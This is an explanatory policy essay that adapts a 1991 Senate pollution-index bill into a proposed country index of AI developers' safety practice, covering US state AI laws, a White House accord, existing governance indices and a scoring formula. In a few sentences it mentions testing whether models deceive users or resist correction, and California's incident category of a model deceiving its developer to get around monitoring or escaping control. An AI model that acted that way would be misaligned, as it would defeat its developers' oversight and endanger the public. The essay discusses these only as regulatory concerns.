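# A country index of AI developers' safety practice, modelled on the 1991 International Pollution Control Index

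## What the 1991 bill proposed

A country index of AI developers' safety practice would give a yearly score to each country whose companies supply artificial intelligence to users abroad. The score would show how closely those companies' precautions against harm match what the country making the index expects of its own companies. The idea comes from S. 984, the International Pollution Deterrence Act, which David Boren, a Democratic senator from Oklahoma, introduced on 25 April 1991. The bill would have put import charges on goods from countries with weak pollution control. One short section would also have ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the main federal pollution regulator, to score the fifty countries that sold most to the United States on how closely their pollution control matched American standards.

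Nobody appears to have published a proposal to build the same index for AI, so an AI version has to start from the bill's own wording. The Senate Finance Committee's *Trade and the Environment* (1992), the record of an October 1991 hearing, reprints the bill in full. Three sentences of the bill describe the index, and they are easier to understand after reading the part that dealt with money.

### Missing rules as a subsidy

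Suppose a government pays a steel mill $20 for every ton it makes. The mill can then undercut foreign rivals that get no such help. Trade law in the United States and many other countries lets the importing government investigate, work out what the subsidy is worth per ton, and charge a countervailing duty of $20 on each ton at the border. The duty cancels the subsidy but, at least in theory, leaves the mill any advantage it has from being good at making steel.

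A mill that is allowed to vent its smoke untreated saves the price of filters. In his statement to the committee, Boren argued that a government which allows this subsidises the mill just as surely as one that gives cash to a loss-making state enterprise. Section 3 of the bill would have amended US tariff law in two places to count a government's "failure to impose and enforce effective pollution controls" as a subsidy. Because this wording covered enforcement as well as legislation, it would also have applied to a country with strict statutes but no inspectors.

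The duty would equal what the foreign producer would have to spend to meet the standards that the United States imposes on makers of the same kind of goods. Boren said that new pollution standards were adding $15 to the cost of a ton of American steel. If a foreign mill would also have to spend $15 a ton to comply, its steel would face a $15 duty. If the mill had newer furnaces and needed only $4 of extra equipment per ton, the duty would be $4, even though American mills were paying $15.

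Boren could have asked for a higher duty. His statement quotes a 1988 article from the *Houston Journal of International Law* which argued that American firms were entitled to a duty equal to a polluter's whole competitive advantage, and that this could exceed the expense the polluter avoids. The bill sets the duty at the avoided expense, which an accountant could estimate.

Half of the revenue would have gone to a fund to help developing countries buy American pollution control equipment, and half to research and development by American companies. The split reflects the two motives behind the bill. The first was that pollution crosses borders, so weak control in Mexico harms people in Arizona. The second was that American companies were paying to comply with rules that their foreign competitors did not face. According to the bill's findings, US spending on environmental protection was about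 $100 billion a year, or 1.5 to 1.7 per cent of gross national product, and was expected to reach about 3 per cent within ten years.

Similar reasoning appeared elsewhere at the time. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade and Environment* (1992), a background paper from Congress's technology research agency, noted that countries with strict standards might regard laxity elsewhere as a "de facto subsidy", and that some people thought countervailing duties might be warranted. Levin (1992), in *The Environment and Trade*, sorts the bills of the period by method. Some would have let the president retaliate against environmental neglect as an unfair trade practice, some would have restricted imports outright, and some, like Boren's, relied on duties. Levin compares all of them to what Congress had done for labour rights. In the mid-1980s it made certain trade benefits for developing countries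 conditional on minimum labour standards, and in 1988, after making no progress in world trade talks, it classed labour abuses as an unfair trade practice.

### Section 5, phrase by phrase

The bill proposes the index separately, in Section 5, which adds a paragraph to the part of the Solid Waste Disposal Act that lists special studies for the EPA to carry out.

The bill told "the Administrator", meaning the head of the EPA, to make the index. The first would have been due 120 days after the bill became law, with a new one every year after that. The Commerce Department calculates countervailing duties in the United States, so different agencies would have scored countries and set the charges.

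The index covers "the top fifty countries", which an office of the Commerce Department identifies by the value of their exports to the United States. As printed, the bill bases the index on "exports to the U.S. from that country's attainment" of pollution standards, where some words seem to be missing between two phrases. According to Boren's summary, printed just before the bill, countries are selected by export value and scored on their attainment of the standards.

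The EPA was to assess fifty countries' attainment in four areas: air, water, hazardous waste and solid waste. It would have had four months to make these two hundred judgements, and Section 5 gave it no power to demand data from foreign factories or ministries.

The index would judge each country's attainment "as compared to the United States". The bill's next sentence gives the purpose of the index as measuring compliance with "standards comparable to or greater than those in the United States". These tests are not quite the same. The first could compare a country with what American law requires or with what American factories achieve, which differ because no country meets all of its own rules. The bill is also unclear about how to rate a country with clean factories but weak pollution laws. Such a country would probably do well, since the bill refers to compliance "within each country",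 which sounds like a reference to conduct. But the wording could also mean compliance with whatever American-level standards the country has enacted, in which case this country would have nothing to comply with.

US law already made a similar comparison for tuna. As Levin explains, a country that wanted to sell certain tuna to the United States had to show that its boats killed dolphins and other marine mammals at a rate comparable to the American fleet's, which meant no more than 1.25 times the American rate for the same year. A foreign fleet could not know until December whether it had complied, and if it had not, an embargo of a year or more began automatically. In 1991 a dispute panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade, ruled against the American restrictions on Mexican tuna, though GATT's council had not adopted the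 ruling when Levin wrote. An index that compares countries with American performance would also have a moving target, but Section 5 attached no embargo to missing it.

The last sentence of Section 5 directs the Administrator to "analyze, in particular," the pollution control technology used by each country's "major export sectors" and the costs those sectors actually incur. If the EPA took this emphasis seriously, a country could pollute its own rivers with factories that supply only the home market, with little effect on its standing in the index. The focus on exporters makes economic sense because they compete with American firms, but it fits less well with the bill's concern for the global environment.

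Section 5 leaves most of the index's design to the EPA. The phrase "analyze, in particular" directs the agency to four areas, but the section provides no formula, scale or weights for them, and no rule for how to treat a country that spends heavily on old technology or installs the best technology cheaply. It also doesn't specify whether the index should be one number per country or a table. The EPA could have complied with the text by producing very different products, and it would have had to devise the calculations for any of them.

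The index does not set the duty, and Section 3 never mentions the index. A government's failure triggers the duty, but the amount depends on what a particular producer would have to spend to meet American standards, so two mills in the same country could face different charges. A mill that already met those standards should owe nothing, however badly its country scored. A mill in a high-scoring country could still owe something if its government had failed to regulate that one industry.

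At the end of the hearing, Boren called the bill "as much a concept as anything else" and said he hoped it would draw attention to the problem in trade negotiations and help build a statistical base. These are reasonable aims for an index, and more modest than its place in a bill about import duties might suggest. Anyone adapting the index to AI can therefore judge the scoring as a source of information without first deciding whether duties are lawful or wise.

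### What became of the bill

The Senate Finance Committee's *Legislative Calendar* (1993) records the bill's history in four dated entries. Boren introduced it with no cosponsors. In May 1991 the committee asked the White House budget office and six other departments and agencies, including the EPA, for comments. The trade subcommittee held its one hearing on 25 October 1991. The State Department sent comments opposing the bill on 24 February 1992, the only reply listed. The calendar does not include the bill among the Senate bills on which the committee or either chamber took action, and it lapsed when that Congress adjourned in October 1992. The EPA never had to produce the index, so there is no record of how the scoring would have worked in practice.

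### AI developers and their foreign users

The AI models discussed here are large computer programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run the program on enormous amounts of text, images and computer code and adjust the numbers until it performs well. The most capable models can hold a conversation, write software, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training one takes a data centre full of specialised chips and a great deal of money, so few companies do it.

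Those that train models among the most capable of their time are frontier developers. Most are in two countries. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A few companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, train strong models on a smaller scale. Boren's list of fifty exporting countries would therefore shrink to a handful, and an index made in Washington would for now be largely an index of China. (An exporting country, in the AI case, is one whose developers supply models or services to users in the country making the index.)

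Most foreign users reach a model through a website or an app, while the model runs in a data centre that the developer owns or rents. Foreign businesses connect their own software to the model over the internet and pay by use, often without telling their customers whose model they are using. In both cases the developer keeps control of the model and can watch for misuse, cut off an account, or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its built-in protections. Several of the leading Chinese developers release their models this way.

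None of this passes through customs, so the bill's import duty would be hard to apply to AI. The bill's rule for choosing countries would also work poorly, because it ranks them by export value and open-weight models are often free. A country could rank near the bottom even if half the world's programmers used its models.

Developers also use their own models inside the company, often before any public release. This involves no export, but a thief could copy the model, or the model could cause damage over the internet while doing its job. Either could harm people in a country that had bought nothing from the developer. Boren's argument that pollution crosses borders therefore applies to AI better than his argument about the price of steel.

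### What safety practice consists of

Safety practice means what a developer does to prevent harm from its models, as distinct from what it publishes or what the law requires. Much of it happens before release, when staff test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or resists correction. They also try to talk the model into doing things it should refuse.

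Their findings should shape the safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program to screen its inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for patterns of abuse. These measures are the closest AI equivalent to a scrubber on a chimney, which cleans the exhaust before it reaches the public. Security is a separate matter of keeping outsiders and the company's own employees from stealing the weights or tampering with them. If security is poor, even excellent safeguards may not protect people from someone who steals the model.

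Incident reporting applies after release, when a developer that discovers a serious failure can tell a regulator, other developers or the public, or fix the problem quietly. In an outside audit, people the developer does not control check some of this work. Their access ranges from a few days with the finished model to internal documents and interviews with staff.

Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. A framework is useful evidence of what a company intends, but usually only the company knows whether staff followed it in the rushed week before a launch. Some pollution would have been easier to check, because an EPA official could have seen the smoke from outside a foreign steelworks.

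### Four positions on an AI version

An AI version of Section 5 needs a replacement for the bill's phrase "attainment of pollution control standards". The option closest to Boren's text is to measure how far foreign developers meet the safety practice that the country making the index requires or expects of its own developers. If the United States made the index, it would compare foreign developers with American practice in each area.

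A rival view is that the index should assess governments. Under S. 984, the fault was a state's failure to impose and enforce rules, so on this view an AI index should score a country's laws, its regulators and their powers. These are mostly public, so a researcher can study them without any company's cooperation.

Supporters of direct rating answer that people are exposed to particular companies' models, and that good laws on paper do not protect people from a careless developer. They would grade each developer's conduct, test its models, and calculate a country score afterwards only if there was still demand for one.

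The remaining position is that one country should not score the others against its own rules. Some who hold it would take the standard from an international agreement, and others would have an assessor independent of any government do the scoring. The most cautious would publish no index until outsiders can see enough of what developers do to score it.

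## Measuring foreign developers against US practice

The case for Boren's design begins with companies like Teepak, which made sausage casings from wood pulp in Danville, Illinois. Its president, James Hermesdorf, told the October 1991 hearing that modernising the Danville plant had cost $7 million for air scrubbers and ventilation and $4 million for dealing with asbestos. Teepak's new competitors abroad did not hold themselves to the same standards and could sell for less. According to EPA figures that Boren quoted in the Senate Finance Committee's record of the hearing, private businesses bore 63 per cent of America's pollution control costs in 1987, and the federal government bore 11 per cent.

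AI developers could make a similar complaint. A company that holds back a model for two months of testing loses two months of sales, and screening every request with a second program uses chips that could serve customers. A rival whose government expects neither can launch sooner and charge less. The complaint is weaker if it concerns only what American law requires, because most of that is documentation, which costs little compared with training a frontier model.

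Boren used the Nogales Wash to show that harm crosses borders. The stream brought sewage and industrial waste from Mexico into Arizona, where hepatitis had reached 20 times the national average. He also argued that strict standards at home could increase pollution worldwide if they drove production to places with weak ones. Something similar happens if an American model refuses to help with a cyberattack and the attacker switches to a foreign model that will. The American developer has paid for the safeguard, but the attack still goes ahead, and the victim may well be American.

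Max Baucus, the Montana Democrat who chaired the hearing, gave a reason for a country to use its own standard. He thought an international environmental standard would be ideal but was probably years away. Until then, he wanted trade rules that let each country hold imports to its own standards, provided that the standards had a sound scientific basis and applied equally to competing domestic producers, and that the imports were injuring those producers. A US agency that had to score foreign AI developers would have the same reason to start with American rules. It could read those rules, ask the officials who enforce them what they mean, and begin scoring without waiting for a treaty.

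A comparison also requires knowing the other country's standard. Clifford Russell, an economist at Vanderbilt University, submitted a statement describing an attempt to find out how several European countries checked on their polluters. A friend who ran a large environmental consultancy in London helped him, but many cells in the resulting table still read "unclear" or "not available". Robert Morris, of the US Council for International Business, warned Boren that you can point to a known subsidy, whereas differences in standards and regulations are "a real morass".

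### How Washington judges foreign fisheries

At least one American agency has since taken on the difficult task of comparing foreign practice with US standards. The Marine Mammal Protection Act bars imports of fish from foreign commercial fisheries that kill or seriously injure marine mammals "in excess of U.S. standards", as Alexa Cole, an official at NOAA Fisheries, put it in *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings* (2025). To sell fish to the United States, an exporting country has to apply to NOAA Fisheries for a comparability finding, an official decision that a fishery's protection of marine mammals meets the American standard.

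NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Import Provisions* explains that the agency decides fishery by fishery, so a country's tuna boats can pass while its crab boats fail. The agency assessed about 2,500 fisheries in the 2025 round, according to its *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*. That August, NOAA Fisheries (2025) announced that all fisheries passed in 89 countries, some passed in 34, and none passed in 12. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Widespread Seafood Import Restrictions to Be Imposed Starting Jan. 1*, put the number of rejected fisheries at 240, or roughly one in ten.

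The United States has refused fish from those 240 fisheries since 1 January 2026. A country with a mixed result can still sell from its approved fisheries, but each shipment under certain product codes needs a signed certificate of admissibility, according to a US customs notice sent to importers through the Cargo Systems Messaging Service. A rejected country may reapply at any time.

The Act avoids the problem Russell could not overcome by making the exporting country apply. A government that wants to sell its crab in the United States has a reason to open its records, because it loses the market if it doesn't respond. Four of the twelve countries that failed completely (Benin, Haiti, Iran and Venezuela) had never applied, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Seafood Import Prohibitions under the Marine Mammal Protection Act Import Provisions*. Section 5 of Boren's bill gave the EPA no comparable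 leverage. An AI index without a penalty would have the same weakness.

The fisheries programme also needed far more than the 120 days that Boren allowed for the first index. The government gave foreign countries five years to develop their own rules before any ban could take effect, and extended the period three times. The findings still ended up in court within six weeks, when seafood companies filed a complaint asking a judge to review the decisions behind the bans (National Restaurant Association, 2025).

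Two features of the programme matter for AI. First, NOAA Fisheries never averaged a country's fisheries into one score. For the 34 countries with mixed results, an average would have hidden which fisheries had passed, which was what importers most needed to know. Second, the agency was judging something countable. Observers can record how many dolphins drown in a net, and scientists can estimate how many deaths the population can sustain. The American rules for AI contain very few quantities like these.

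### The American standard in December 2026

An index on Boren's model has to compare foreign developers with what the United States requires or expects of its own. No single document sets out that standard for AI, so whoever made the index would have to assemble it from three state laws and a voluntary agreement between six companies and the White House.

California's SB 53 came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. If the company and its affiliates together also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting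 New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the measures the company applies in response, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

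The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short factual report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Incidents include thefts of model weights that lead to injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially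 higher risk of catastrophe. The incident reports stay confidential, but from 2027 the public gets an anonymised annual summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same two thresholds. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows. Large developers must also register with a new state office, which opened its registration website on 10 November, as Bot Mutiny reported in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the website opened, the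 state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but that approach could in principle involve very little outside assessment.

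The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, dates from 29 September 2026. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia, all of them American, as Hiscott and Hendrycks noted in *AISN #83* (2026). The two-page document describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

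- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
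- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone else and oversees the repairs.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed to some in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump described the accord as morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

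A federal agency that built an index on this material would be in an odd position. The enforceable parts come from states, and Steptoe notes that the federal government's AI Action Plan threatened action against states whose AI rules the government considers burdensome. Some federal expectations may also be secret, and an index could not fairly score a developer in Hangzhou against a standard the developer cannot read. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, and in September a group of advocates was still asking the president to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process.

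### Rules that developers write for themselves

If a country limits the dust in factory exhaust to 100 milligrams per cubic metre, an inspector who measures 150 at one factory and 80 at another knows that the first is over the limit by 50. The same exhaust would give the same reading in Ohio and Taiwan, so factories in the two places can be compared directly.

Suppose two AI developers are subject to SB 53. The first writes in its framework that it will spend one day testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and it does so. The second promises three months of trials with outside biologists but stops after two months. Only the second has broken the law, although most people would rather have its model in use. An index that scored legal compliance would wrongly rank the first developer above the second.

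Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as working through disclosure and written frameworks. A company that misstates its compliance with its own framework can break the law, but the law mostly leaves each company to decide how much safety to promise.

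A few of the duties set a fixed standard that an assessor can check, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours or having an outside auditor. For the rest, the index-maker would have to define the expected level from what American developers actually do. Which company to use, or whether to take an average, makes a real difference to the scores. The accord may eventually help, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. But their January commitment is only to have minimum internal standards in place, and the list of dates includes none for publishing them.

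Boren's bill presented the pollution index as a measurement against rules that Congress and the EPA had already set. With AI, the agency doing the scoring would also be setting much of the US standard, so foreign developers would have good reason to ask who had agreed to it.

### Which foreign developers the laws already reach

The state laws are not limited to American companies. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a large enough model, and does not mention nationality. New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part in New York", according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so it seems to cover a Chinese company that offers a large enough model to New Yorkers through an app. SB 53 probably covers open-weight models too, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy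 or modify.

If so, the laws treat American and foreign developers alike, but enforcement differs. A $1 million fine is easy to collect from a company in San Francisco but may be impossible to collect from one with no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

Many foreign developers could also fall below the thresholds. In California, a company with $200 million in revenue that has trained a model above the computing threshold would have to publish the short factual report, report critical incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework or summaries of the risks from internal use. A small company with a large parent might still exceed the revenue threshold, because the revenue of affiliates counts, and Steptoe thinks affiliates could include major investors. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so only the computing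 threshold is in doubt.

The computing threshold could let some capable models through as well. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, times the number of word fragments in its training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion fragments would need about

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (3 \times 10^{13}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25}$$

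calculations, less than a fifth of the threshold. Later rounds of training count towards the total too, but a developer with efficient methods could produce a strong model and still owe California and New York nothing.

An index-maker then has to decide which standard a small foreign developer should meet. Boren's two motives lead to different answers. If the aim is fair competition, the foreign company should face only the requirements that an American company of its size faces, in line with Baucus's condition that imports and domestic products meet the same standard. If the aim is to protect people from harm, revenue should not affect the standard, since a model with poor safeguards is just as dangerous when its developer earns little. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and could require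 further legislation.

The argument from harm is the stronger of the two for AI, so it makes sense to apply the large-developer standard to every company in the index. The agency would then have to score small American developers in the same way and publish the results, because otherwise it would be penalizing foreign developers for omissions it allows American ones.

### Building the index

The index-maker first chooses areas of practice to replace Boren's categories of air, water, hazardous waste and solid waste. Four areas cover most of what the American rules and the accord address.

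| Area | What state law makes large developers address | What the accord adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Danger thresholds, and assessment of new models against them | Monitoring during training, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Safeguards | Measures against the risks found, and a review of whether they are adequate before release | Controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways; an internal team to check controls |
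| Security and internal use | Protection of unreleased weights; risks from the company's own use of its models | Monitoring that starts before any release |
| Reporting and audit | Incident reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York); annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | An external auditor and a board committee |

Every developer then gets an attainment score in each area, from 0 for meeting none of the home standard to 1 for meeting all of it. One way to produce the score, if assessors can get the information they need, is a checklist. For testing, they could ask whether the developer has danger thresholds in writing, tests each new model against them before release, does so before using the model extensively inside the company, tests again after substantial changes, and involves outsiders. A developer that did everything except involve outsiders would score four out of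 five, or 0.8. Assessors could award half marks for items a developer only partly meets.

The index needs a rule for scoring developers that exceed the American level on the checklist. If a developer met all five points and took two further precautions that American companies don't take, its uncapped score would be seven out of five, or 1.4. If it scored only 0.2 for security, its average over the two areas would be 0.8 without a cap and 0.6 with scores capped at 1. The uncapped average would make the developer look fairly safe even though its weights would be easy to steal.

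For that reason the formula caps each score at 1. This fits the bill's wording, because Section 5 was to measure compliance, and a country that exceeds a standard has complied with it. But the cap means that a country whose developers were well ahead of America's would score the same as one whose developers barely matched them, so officials in Washington could not learn from the index that US practice lagged. A separate list of the areas where a developer exceeded the standard would partly solve this problem.

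The remaining steps combine the scores. Each developer's four scores are averaged with equal weight, and the developers count in proportion to their share of the country's exports of AI to the United States, however the agency decides to measure exports. In symbols, if developer $i$ has export share $w_i$ and scores $s_{i1}$ to $s_{i4}$, the country's attainment is

$$A = \sum_i w_i \times \frac{s_{i1} + s_{i2} + s_{i3} + s_{i4}}{4}$$

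where no score exceeds 1 and the export shares add up to 1.

Section 5 singled out technology and costs, so a faithful AI version also needs a technology score $T$ and a cost score $C$, each again between 0 and 1. The technology score would compare the exporters' safety tools, such as programs that screen requests, with those that American developers use. The cost score could compare spending. If American developers put 4 per cent of their budgets into safety and the foreign ones put in 2 per cent, the cost score would be 0.5. Whether either figure says much about safety is open to dispute, which is a reason to give them less weight than attainment. With half the weight on attainment and a quarter on each of the others, the country index is

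$$I = 0.5A + 0.25T + 0.25C$$

### A worked example

In this invented example, a country has two developers. Developer A accounts for 70 per cent of the country's AI exports to the United States and Developer B for 30 per cent. The table gives their attainment scores, and the last row gives the export-weighted figure for the country.

| | Testing | Safeguards | Security and internal use | Reporting and audit | Average |
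|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (70%) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Developer B (30%) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Country | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.44 |

The country's attainment is 0.7 × 0.5 plus 0.3 × 0.3, which comes to 0.44. If its technology score is 0.6 and its cost score 0.5, the index is

$$0.5 \times 0.44 + 0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.22 + 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.495$$

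The country's score of 0.495 means that it meets about half of a checklist, after an adjustment for tools and spending that raised the score from 0.44. The score doesn't show that the country's developers are half as safe as America's, though a newspaper would probably report it that way. The last row of the table is more useful for deciding what to worry about, since it shows reasonable testing and very little outside scrutiny.

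The weights also determine how much each improvement raises a country's index. Suppose Developer A doubled its score for security and internal use from 0.4 to 0.8, which would be a major undertaking. Its average would rise to 0.6, the country's attainment to 0.51, and the index to 0.53. The index would rise by the same amount if the country's developers raised their safety spending from 2 per cent of their budgets to a little under 2.6 per cent, whatever they spent the money on.

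A score of 1 means that a developer does everything the American standard requires, and American developers may themselves fall short of that. In early December 2026, for example, the accord's signatories still had several weeks to hire their external auditors. If American developers averaged 0.8 on the same checklist, the invented country's attainment of 0.44 would be 55 per cent of the American level. Section 5 called for attainment "as compared to the United States", so an agency following the bill would need to score American developers too and publish their result beside the others.

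The American standard will also keep changing as the newer state laws take effect. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The agency compiling the index could publish the checklist each January and score that year's practice against it, so that developers would not have to wait until December to learn the standard, as the tuna fleets did.

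Scores could still fall without any developer becoming less careful. Suppose the 2028 checklist added an annual audit as a sixth point under reporting and audit. A developer that had met one point out of five would now meet one out of six, and its score would fall from 0.2 to 0.17. To separate this effect from a real decline, the agency could rescore the previous year's practice on the new checklist.

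## Scoring national laws and institutions

The main practical reason to score governments is that their laws and institutions are mostly public. An index of governments can also cover countries that have no frontier developer, such as Peru and Norway. A government can act on a bad result because it controls its own laws and can hire more inspectors.

### The existing indices

Several groups already publish indices like this, though none measures countries against American practice. The closest in subject is Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025). Yi Zeng, who led the project, was then a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. A Chinese state research programme helped to pay for the work. The team scored 40 countries on six pillars:

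- Governance environment combines a cybersecurity rating with a count of AI safety incidents. More incidents mean a lower score.
- National institutions covers AI safety institutes and similar bodies.
- Governance instruments covers laws and technical guidelines.
- Research status counts papers and patents on AI safety.
- International participation counts declarations signed and meetings attended.
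- Existential safety preemption covers planning against AI that could threaten human survival.

The United States came first with 76.0 out of 100, followed by Britain (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Peru came last with 15.8. No government earned any points for existential planning, which made up 60 per cent of the last pillar. The other 40 per cent came from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had given to companies. Google DeepMind's grade counted towards Britain's score because the laboratory is in London, although an American company owns it.

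Zeng's group also produces a broader index, described in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It began in 2024 with 14 countries and now covers 40, using 43 indicators in four pillars. Beijing's city government helped to fund it. China rose to first place in 2025 and the United States fell to second, mainly because the US government had repealed an executive order on AI safety. One of the four pillars measures how much AI a country has, including its data centres, patents and private investment, which is like counting steel mills in a country's favour in Boren's pollution control index.

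Members of the same team wrote the newest assessment, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributions from staff at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and other companies. It examines 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Most of the countries did fairly well on institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

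The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance released a separate index, the *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, in Shanghai in July 2026. China's central government and the city of Shanghai back the centre, which is at Fudan University, according to the China Daily article *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The index gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Among 40 economies, the United States scored 77.5 and China 71.4, compared with an average of 39.3.

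According to the full Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, the centre averages 37 indicators into 11 groups, then averages the groups into the four dimensions. The "trustworthy" group is the closest to safety. It consists of an incident count, a measure of governance tools and a rating of government maturity, and it makes up half of the responsibility dimension, or one eighth of the total. The other seven eighths include supercomputers, renewable energy capacity and finance for digital infrastructure in poorer countries. The researchers estimated missing figures from those of the most similar countries. France scored highest on responsibility (79.7), ahead of China (78.0) and the United States (77.2).

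The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), from South Africa, has the widest coverage. Its second edition compares 135 countries on how well they protect human rights from AI, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's announcement, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Canadian and British public funds paid for most of it, and the centre hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence. According to the index itself, a country also loses points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

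| Index | Countries | First place | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 | United States | 76.0 | 72.7 |
| Zeng and colleagues' AGILE Index | 40 | China | 2nd | 1st |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | 40 | United States | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| *Global Index on Responsible AI* | 135 | Norway | 53.3 | 43.6 |

China leads one of these indices and scores below Nigeria in another. The choice of indicators probably matters more than who funds the index, since two of the three Chinese-made rankings put the United States first. The Shanghai centre gives points for releasing open-weight models and financing infrastructure abroad, and China ranks first in the world on both. The centre also writes that its four dimensions closely match China's own ideas about governing AI. An American agency that based its checklist on American rules would be open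 to a similar objection.

### What European and Chinese law require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model in the earlier example, at $1.8 \times 10^{25}$, would exceed the European threshold but not California's.

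The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, so they cover OpenAI as well as Mistral.

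China has no general AI statute. Its main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Before offering the public a service that could sway opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The company must also use lawfully obtained training data and keep out banned content, including calls to overthrow the state and ethnic discrimination. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

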